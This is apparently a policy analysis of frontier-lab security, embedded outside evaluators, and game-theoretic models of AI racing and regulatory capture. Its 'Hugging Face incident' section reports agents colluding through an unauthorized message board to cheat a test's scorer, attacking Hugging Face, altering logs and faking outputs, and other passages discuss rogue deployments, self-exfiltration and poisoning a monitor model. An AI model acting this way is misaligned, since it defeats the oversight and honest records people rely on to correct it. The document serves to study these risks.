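Labs used to give outside evaluators a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because a misaligned model could do serious damage while only the lab's staff are using it. The danger also depends partly on whether the lab's monitors cover every use. Evaluators therefore need to see the models and procedures that a security team most wants to hide.

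Two labs began to allow this in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

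In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) give some of the terms.

| Evaluator | Access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | Anthropic can require redactions; METR can disclose that it did and whether they affected important findings |
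| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Limited access for six staff over four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use | Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers.

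METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the company's secrecy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR could support this criticism with evidence that other outsiders lacked because it had seen a private version of the risk report.

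However, nobody else can check METR's reasoning as thoroughly. This is a serious problem because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the report and its redactions. Anthropic's Pip White refused to provide the full text in a letter of December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off". In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

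Information that speeds up a commercial rival could also help a state or a careless developer, so Anthropic's redactions may protect the public as well as the company's profits. Without seeing the redacted text, readers can't tell how much the redactions serve each purpose.

Redactions have mattered less for other questions. In early 2026 METR was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study the risks from AI agents used inside those companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the companies made an important redaction that the report did not explicitly mention. Evaluators can often show that a model misbehaves without revealing how the lab built it, but showing how fast a lab's research is progressing may require revealing the details that competitors want.

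Outside access also depends on the lab's consent. In September, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's evaluator program but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

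Limits on talking to staff especially hinder outside scrutiny. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organizations seem to have permission to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

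Labs have a good security reason for such rules, since internal messages contain research secrets and a hacker took some from OpenAI's messaging system in 2023. But an employee who fears retaliation may not come forward if the company has to know about the conversation. Intensive monitoring of staff, which the SL5 draft requires for the most sensitive roles, would catch a whistleblower as easily as a spy. A lab could reduce the harm by agreeing on a confidential channel to a regulator or outside evaluator, with secure handling of whatever the employee discloses.

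Academics can test released and open-weight models, but they can't repeat an experiment on a model that only a lab's staff and chosen evaluators may use. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Transluce says that evaluators inside a lab cannot replace other forms of public transparency.

### Making outside access secure

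The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are early versions of secure access, in which auditors examine evidence where it is held instead of receiving a copy. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest, and they then work on devices OpenAI provides. Transluce will publicly report which requests for more access OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the unredacted findings, but the public won't.

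Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. The strictest restricts information to a small group even within METR. This limits how much one careless or disloyal person can leak.

Under Nevo's assumption that a lab can be 98 percent sure that each person is loyal, adding six evaluators to 50 employees with full access raises the chance of at least one disloyal insider from about 64 to 68 percent. Adding the same six to a group of ten raises it from 18 to 28 percent. Outsiders become a larger share of the risk as a lab tightens its own access. The solution is to let evaluators query a model and inspect records without being able to copy the weights. An interpretability team may need more access, but it could run its analysis inside the enclave.

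Evaluators can also improve security. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal agent-monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A lab that allowed no outside access might not have found those vulnerabilities before a spy or one of its own models did.

### Defending against a lab's own models

Like a disloyal employee, a misaligned model is already inside the lab and may have access to valuable systems. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab as a distinct insider threat. They write that the defenses against this threat "substantially overlap" with those against states.

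A hardware limit on outgoing data stops weights from leaving the lab, whether a spy or the model itself is sending them. Signed code makes it harder for either to install a hidden program, and narrow permissions limit what either can reach. A lab with these controls doesn't need to trust its models as much, so some of its security budget is also alignment spending.

AI companies already need to contain the agents they run internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

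A limit on outgoing data would not stop a model from doing harm inside the lab, where it might write flawed code for a safety experiment or help train a successor with the same hidden goal. The SL5 draft does not yet include measures specifically for misaligned AI. Containing a misaligned model also requires people or other AI systems to check its work, which is as much a research problem as a security one.

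### Tampering

The Apollo employee argues that an attacker could cause a catastrophe without stealing any weights. Labs can tightly limit what leaves an isolated network because experiment results are usually small. But they have to let in much more, because training requires large amounts of outside data, and an attacker could hide harmful examples in it.

The monitoring system is an obvious target. If a lab uses a trusted model to check a more capable one that it doesn't trust, an attacker who corrupts the trusted model's training could make it overlook certain behavior. The lab would still believe its safeguards worked. Tampering could also make a well-aligned model dangerous. The employee fears that developers would put fewer controls around such a model because they would see less need for them.

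The employee guesses that attackers will want to steal models more than sabotage them, but that sabotage would be much easier than theft once a lab has reasonable security. Thiergart and colleagues add that coordinated attacks on both software and training data could do more damage than either alone. Their draft requires checks on outside data, but these can't yet stop a sophisticated attacker.

The risk of tampering strengthens the case for security regardless of what a thief would do. The earlier formula put the chance of a good outcome at *a*(1 − *t* × *h*), where *a* is the chance that the developer's own safety measures work. With *a* at 0.6, *t* at 0.5 and *h* at 0.3, the result was 0.51. A 10 percent chance that tampering defeats the safety measures would lower *a* to 0.54 and the result to about 0.46. Preventing the tampering would then do slightly more good than halving the chance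 of theft. Someone who thinks theft is rarely ruinous can therefore still rank security highly, but should favor checking data and code over guarding weights.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and tampered with safety-relevant records. They were taking a hacking test in separate, restricted environments. One agent decided it could not solve its task legitimately and set up an unauthorized message board. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

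They most often joined to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring system. They had already found a way to cheat, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for it. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, investigated the incident with METR.

The incident is strong evidence for the value of ordinary containment. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and one found credentials for Hugging Face. Tighter control over shared systems and credentials could have made the attack harder. Protected records also proved useful. Agents altered some logs they could reach, but the investigators did not see them succeed in editing the source of the transcripts used in the investigation. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately faked, though the fakes were easy to notice.

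The incident is much weaker evidence for SL5, because no foreign spy was involved and simpler isolation might have been enough. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation would not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how far the agents had got into its systems. OpenAI later said that agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after July 13.

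Those limits also make the investigation a useful test of outside scrutiny. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to the blog beSpacific (2026), which reposted the opening of their report. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, and made no important redactions beyond those the report mentions. OpenAI restricted what the public learned more by controlling the investigation's scope than by controlling the report's text.

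Better containment could have prevented the break-in, but not the agents' willingness to cheat. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate how training and working conditions produce such motives, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. Those researchers may need to run experiments on the models involved, so a lab that restricts access to a dangerous model should still give them a secure way to study it.

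## Does better security encourage labs and states to race?

Better security probably gives rival governments more reason to race, because a country that falls behind can no longer expect to catch up by stealing models. The effect on companies is likely smaller, since investors already invest heavily in models that spies could steal. Security also gives whoever is ahead more time for safety work, though they may not use it that way.

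### Why protection raises the stakes

If a rival will soon steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing hurts less, so better security could encourage racing. People have raised this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the post *Hot Take*, Peter Jordan imagines two extreme worlds. In one, anyone can steal any model, so nobody can profit from training one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, arrives only if a rich group pays for it as philanthropy. In the other, theft is impossible, and the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else. The real world lies in between, and Jordan suspects that each step toward the secure extreme makes racing more attractive.

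Jordan raises this only as a doubt, and accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who mainly fears misuse.

In a two-player example, having the only copy of a powerful model is worth 100, sharing it with a rival is worth 40 to each, and having no model is worth 0. If the loser steals the winner's model with probability *p*, the winner can expect 100(1 − *p*) + 40*p* and the loser 40*p*. The gap between them is 100(1 − *p*), which grows as better security lowers *p*.

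| Chance of theft | Winner expects | Loser expects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 52 | 32 | 20 |
| 20% | 88 | 8 | 80 |

The larger the gap between the payoffs of winning and losing, the more a player will sacrifice for speed. Suppose the gap is 20 when theft is likely and 80 when it is unlikely. If careful testing lowers a lab's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, it reduces the lab's expected payoff by 2 in the first case and 8 in the second. A lab that values the testing at 5 would therefore test only when theft is likely.

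The risk of theft also weakens the incentive to build a model at all. If building one costs 30 and the chance of theft is 80 percent, the winner can expect to net 22, while a player who builds nothing can expect 32 from stealing. Each player would therefore rather let the other build first. If the chance of theft is 20 percent, the winner can expect to net 58, and a player who waits to steal can expect only 8.

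Protection affects both players even if only one of them has it. Suppose one player cuts its risk of theft to 20 percent while its rival's stays at 80 percent. The gap rises from 20 to 56 for the protected player and from 20 to 44 for the rival. The rival's gap rises, even though its own security hasn't improved, because it can no longer count on stealing.

### What a protected lead is worth

AI Lab Watch argues the opposite. If others can immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer can't give safety much priority without falling behind. Protecting the model from theft would let the developer slow down.

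Suppose a lab has a 12-month lead that a theft would erase. Its expected usable lead is 2.4 months if the chance of theft is 80 percent and 9.6 months if it is 20 percent. Security that lowers the chance from 80 to 20 percent therefore quadruples both the stakes of the race and the time the leader can expect to have for safety work. The higher stakes put pressure on everyone from the start, while the extra time helps only if someone has a lead and spends it on safety.

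Whatever the average, the leader actually has either a 12-month lead or none, and if it can't detect thefts, it doesn't know which. A cautious lab might therefore keep hurrying in case a rival already has its model. To make full use of its lead, the leader needs good monitoring as well as strong defenses.

Security also protects a lead only against rivals that would have relied on stealing. If another American lab has come within three months of the leader through its own research, the leader has three months to use, however well it guards its weights.

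Theft can itself speed up a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points to AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which a foreign power obtains the weights of a model called Agent-2, followed by a sprint to copy and scale it up. Thieves also escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, encourage companies to deploy their models safely.

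### Would a leader slow down?

The heads of the leading labs say they would like to slow down together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two of them at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

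All of this evidence concerns a joint slowdown, so it is only weak evidence about what one company would do with a lead that nobody could steal. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as saying that the company will slow its development only if the whole industry does, which suggests that Anthropic might not slow down if it had such a lead.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioral experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a race. A safe choice moved them forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but increased their own risk of a setback. The race lasted at least five rounds, by which point someone who always chose the unsafe option could be two and a half steps ahead of an opponent who always chose the safe one.

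The researchers concluded that a taste for risk could not by itself explain the unsafe choices. Early habits, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind also mattered. This somewhat supports the idea that a leader with a secure lead would be more careful. But a follower that could no longer steal would have more to fear, so the finding also suggests that security could make followers more reckless. The experiment did not include theft, and people playing a game may not behave like a company's board.

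### The Armstrong model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

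If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and its rivals get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. To overtake, the second team must set its safety more than *Δ* below the leader's, so winning would give it at most *s* − *Δ*. Staying behind gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

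*s* − *Δ* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ *Δ* ÷ *e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (*Δ* ÷ *e*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the safety level to 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include theft, so applying it to security requires an inference. Theft of the finished AI would make losing less bad, which has the same effect as lower enmity. In the two-player example, when the chance of theft is 80 percent, the loser expects a payoff of 32 and the winner 52, which corresponds to an enmity of 1 − 32 ÷ 52, or 0.38. When the chance is 20 percent, the enmity is 0.91. Theft during the race would instead eliminate the lead, leaving the former leader with a safety level of 0.

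The table shows the leader's average safety if its lead is 0.3. The last row assumes that theft during the race and theft of the finished AI are equally likely and independent.

| | 80% chance of theft | 20% chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves can take only the finished AI | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Thieves can also erase the lead during the race | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Better security makes the race much more dangerous in the first row and somewhat safer in the second. The second row is closer to reality, because labs produce valuable models and methods throughout a race. So the objection that security encourages racing is strongest against measures that protect only the final, decisive model, and weaker against measures that protect a lab's work throughout the race. Disaster is likely in most of these cases because the assumed lead is small.

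Security also hides how far a lab has got, and the effect of that depends on enmity. With two teams and *μ* equal to 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |

Total ignorance is safest, but security can't produce it because a lab knows a good deal about its own models. Realistically, better security moves the race from the first row to the second. In this example, that leaves the risk unchanged when the rivals are bitter enemies and raises it when they are milder rivals.

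### What newer models add

In the Armstrong model, teams choose their safety level once. Several models from 2026 let developers choose their speed, and some let them respond to each other over time. None of these models includes weight theft.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) studies three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In an illustrative scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If they all followed the pace that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6 percent.

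Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. The table shows the results when a head start matters more or less for winning it.

| How much a head start matters | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 55 | 12% |
| Half as much | 29.4 | 49% |
| Baseline | 18 | 75% |
| Twice as much | 14.6 | 81% |

If security makes being first more valuable, these results support Jordan's worry. However, doubling the importance of a head start adds only 6 percentage points to the risk, because labs that are already racing can't go much faster, while halving it removes 26 points. In this scenario, security would do more harm by removing a chance to calm the race than by intensifying it further.

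Gan also finds that labs would slow to the jointly best pace if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, since none could then get ahead. Perfect theft among the labs would have a similar effect. The comparison is loose, because actual theft is secret, often late and mostly done by foreign states, and Gan leaves those states out. The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous than the scenario assumes. Averaged across two methods of calculation, it accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and coordination in the baseline, but 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe.

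One result also weakens the argument for a protected lead. If a single lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the other two reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50 to 35 percent. This lowers the risk to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as a rule for all three would bring.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Running ahead of safety research exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, both racing and a joint slowdown are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the danger is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable.

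In the cooperative outcome, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety research pauses to let its rival catch up, and then both advance at the pace of safety research. The leader gives up its lead because it expects restraint in return. If it expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down can be worse for it than racing, though sometimes only slightly. In one numerical example, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 to the leader, and racing immediately is worth 0.345.

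The same example roughly shows how theft would change the incentive to race. Without theft, racing is stable until a measure of the danger reaches 1. If each firm instantly copied the other's advances, the two would always be level, and racing would beat a joint slowdown only below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, then, firms would have a reason to race under perfect security but not under perfect theft. This is again an inference, but it is the clearest support for the objection in these models.

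Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new models for a while before deploying them, which would let a firm race secretly and build a lead before its rival noticed. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, six months of secrecy let a firm gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In much of the intermediate range, a joint slowdown therefore holds only if the period of secrecy is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* also shows that when firms can stop only once, both may race until disaster strikes if news that a rival has stopped arrives too slowly. This is the only stable outcome if each firm has enough doubt that the other is rational.

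Labs can reduce this problem without exposing their weights. Rivals need to know only roughly how capable a lab's models are, and that takes far less information than they would need to build one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could track unreleased models, which would shorten or remove the period of secrecy. The redactions in METR's October report show how hard it is to agree on what to disclose.

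*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives more support to the argument for a protected lead. In its model of two countries, a follower six months behind the leader initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, not six, because there is less to learn as the gap closes. Gan's equations imply that catching up would take about 15 months if diffusion were halved and about 20 if it ended. Security could block only part of diffusion, which includes published research as well as secrets. The model doesn't include theft of weights, which could close the gap at once.

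A joint pause is also easier to sustain when the follower would take longer to catch up, because each country has more time to respond if the other cheats. In Gan's main example, a pause can last only while the follower would need at least about seven months to catch up. That time shrinks as both countries add chips, and it reaches the seven-month limit after 18.9 months. Security could extend the pause by slowing diffusion, so it may support an agreement between countries even though it raises the stakes if they have none.

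### Why investors fund labs that spies could rob

Jordan noticed that the objection seems to imply that if governments can almost certainly steal from any of the three biggest labs, nobody will invest heavily in building AGI. Yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in one funding round to do that.

A theft by spies costs a lab almost no revenue, so investors have little reason to care about security against states, and improving it would barely affect how much they invest. It also wouldn't change the race between American labs, since a theft by China doesn't help OpenAI catch Anthropic.

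Stolen weights may also save a thief less than Jordan assumes. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers improve models mainly by using more computing power each time the models run. A thief who wanted to use such a model on a large scale would still have to pay most of the cost. If training costs $1 billion and running the model for all its users costs $10 billion, the thief saves only about 9 percent of the total. Theft would then do less to even out the race, so preventing theft would intensify the race less. But preventing theft would also matter less for safety, so this argument weakens both the objection and the case for security.

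Investors in a lab are also paying for its customers, its chips and researchers who can build the next model if the last one is stolen. Jordan finds it equally puzzling that companies invest in models they give away, but Moonshot and Zhipu keep training open-weight models. This shows that a developer can find a model worth building without having exclusive control of its weights.

Two further explanations are less reassuring. Investors may underestimate the risk because no theft of a frontier model's weights has become public. A known theft could then reduce investment, and preventing one would sustain it. Or investors may expect labs to become secure before their models are valuable enough for a state to try seriously to steal them. In that case investment does depend on security, as Jordan suggests, but much of the effect on investment has already happened.

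Weak security does not seem to have held back the labs' spending much. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power despite a security rating no better than SL3. Better security would therefore probably add only slightly to companies' incentive to race.

### Rival governments

Investors' behavior is weaker evidence about governments, which care about military power as well as revenue. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) illustrates their choice with a simple game. Two countries get 3 each if neither races and 1 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

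Adding theft can reverse this. Suppose that if only one country races, the other steals its model with probability *p*, after which each gets 2. The racer's expected payoff is then 4 − 2*p*, and the other country's is 2*p*.

| Chance of theft | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | Race |
| 20% | 3.6 | 0.4 | Race |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.6 | Hold back |

A country's best choice switches at 50 percent. Above that, it does better by holding back whatever the other country does, because it can share in the rival's success without racing. In this game, better security could lead two countries to race when they would otherwise be content to wait.

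The result depends on the loser getting nothing. *Against racing to AGI* questions that assumption, because a country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate a rival. If a country slightly behind is still reasonably safe, security raises the stakes much less. But governments act on what they believe, and the paper warns that if they believe AGI would give a decisive advantage, they have a reason to attack a rival before it builds AGI. A government that can no longer steal a rival's technology might be more tempted to attack.

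A leader could also lower the stakes by promising to share the benefits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the Armstrong model. Firms commit to donating part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, so a firm loses less if a rival wins. If the winner gives away half the prize, and every firm values the donations as highly as its own victory, the effective enmity halves and the leader's safety level doubles, up to the maximum of 1. Firms can share profits this way without handing over the weights.

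Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain by joining such a scheme, especially when the race is most dangerous. But a winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise, and a rival government could not enforce it in court. Security makes this worse, because a winner whose model nobody can steal has less to lose by keeping all the benefits. A country that wants to protect its labs without alarming its rivals would therefore do better to share some benefits early, while the rivals can still check that it is keeping its promise.

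## Does the case for security serve incumbents and closed models?

Incumbents spend money and slow themselves down when they guard their own weights, so it is an odd way to keep competitors out. But the reasons for guarding a dangerous model are also reasons not to publish an equally capable one, which helps companies that sell closed models. Companies can also point to foreign theft when they ask governments for protection from rivals or relief from regulation.

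### Can small developers afford strict rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of it. In 2025 he called the company's conduct a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that were hurting startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In March 2026 he complained that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell AI chips abroad. The advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that he allowed that Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than commercial.

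The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for startups, makes a similar complaint. Its *AIN Executive Order Statement* says that differing state laws create "barriers few startups can overcome".

These complaints are about AI regulation in general, but the reasoning also applies to security. A shielded building or a team that vets staff costs a small developer about as much as it costs a large one. Suppose a strict standard costs every developer $500 million a year in equipment and staff, plus 5 percent of its revenue because research slows.

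| Annual revenue | Equipment and staff | Slower research | Total share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | 5% | 55% |
| $10 billion | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| $68 billion (Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026) | 0.7% | 5% | 5.7% |

Relative to its size, the smallest company bears almost ten times the burden of the largest. But the largest still loses $3.9 billion a year, mostly through slower research, so it also has reason to resist the standard.

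A company that can raise $5 billion for a training run can probably raise another $500 million to protect the result. The standard would be a bigger obstacle for a developer that gets close to the frontier cheaply, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

Lawmakers can spare small companies by applying a rule only above a threshold. A revenue threshold would exempt most startups, including any with a dangerous model but few customers. A capability threshold would cover those startups. But if better methods keep making training about three times as efficient each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $110 million in two years, so a fixed capability threshold would apply to smaller and smaller companies. Lawmakers could safely raise it only if the world had learned to cope with models at the old level.

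Cheaper security would reduce any advantage that security requirements give incumbents. Brundage expects public security tools to be especially valuable to developers with fewer resources, and doesn't want every AI system locked down.

Sacks has also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. They do, but an industry can thrive with little room for small companies. Anthropic has proposed a regulator modeled on the one for American aviation, and two companies build most of the world's large passenger jets. Safety rules are only one reason for that, but they make it harder for a third company to enter.

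### Do incumbents ask for these rules?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who don't understand a technology seek help from the companies that dominate it, and those companies have their own interests. Weight security is especially vulnerable to this because few people outside the labs know how the labs protect their models. Security engineers from frontier labs belong to the technical group behind the draft SL5 standard, and they might favor measures that suit their employers' systems. But the draft requires far more than any lab does now, so the labs' influence has not made the standard convenient for them.

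Experts on regulatory capture worry more about weak rules than about strict ones that keep competitors out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Fifteen of them said industry exerts this influence partly through agenda-setting, or shaping which issues policymakers take up.

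*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles, including lobbying, disregard for existing laws and officials taking jobs in industry. The most common justifications were largely arguments against rules: that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake.

The study is better evidence of which tactics exist than of how common or effective they are. A quarter of the articles came from a set that experts chose because it concerned capture. The two people who labeled each article chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles before discussing their differences. The researchers don't claim that the tactics caused any particular policy.

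The companies' lobbying supports the same conclusion. In a 2025 submission to the US government, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, OpenAI argued that state rules could weaken the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Birhane and colleagues also cite reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg formed a political fund with tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

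Anthropic is the main exception. It has asked governments to use regulation to encourage strong cybersecurity at frontier labs. In 2026 it also backed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The companies differed over testing rather than protection against theft, so this is only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a security mandate.

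Anthropic might gain from strict rules if it already does more than its competitors to meet them. But the larger companies have not worked together to impose such rules on everyone else. Most of them have asked to reduce the duties they would have to pay for themselves.

### From the 2024 NTIA report to a possible ban

Developers and users of open-weight models worry that if people come to think of a leaked model as a disaster, they may see publishing a model's weights as reckless.

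Zuckerberg used the risk of theft to argue for publishing models. In 2024, when Meta was the leading American developer of open-weight models, he wrote that stealing a model was "relatively easy" and that most technology companies did little to prevent it. He argued that China would get the models anyway, so keeping them closed would mainly hurt America's allies and smaller organizations (quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*). This argument depends on labs being insecure. If a lab could reliably keep its weights from China, closing a model would have some benefit, though the drawbacks might still outweigh it.

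That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reported on the same question. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares three options: restricting the publication of powerful models' weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring and advised against restrictions. Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, summarized the report as finding too little evidence to justify restrictions. The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, welcomed the report in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024).

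NTIA wrote that limits might become appropriate later, and warned that evidence of a danger might emerge only after developers had released models capable of causing it.

The attack on South Korean banks and Epoch AI's Firefox test have since provided some evidence of the kind NTIA wanted the government to watch for. Both involved open-weight models.

Kimi K3 then approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. By late July 2026, US officials were considering sanctioning Chinese labs accused of distillation and, according to some reports, banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Sacks opposed treating openness as the problem, while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)).

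### The July 2026 open letter

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organizations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, and by August 3 Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories.

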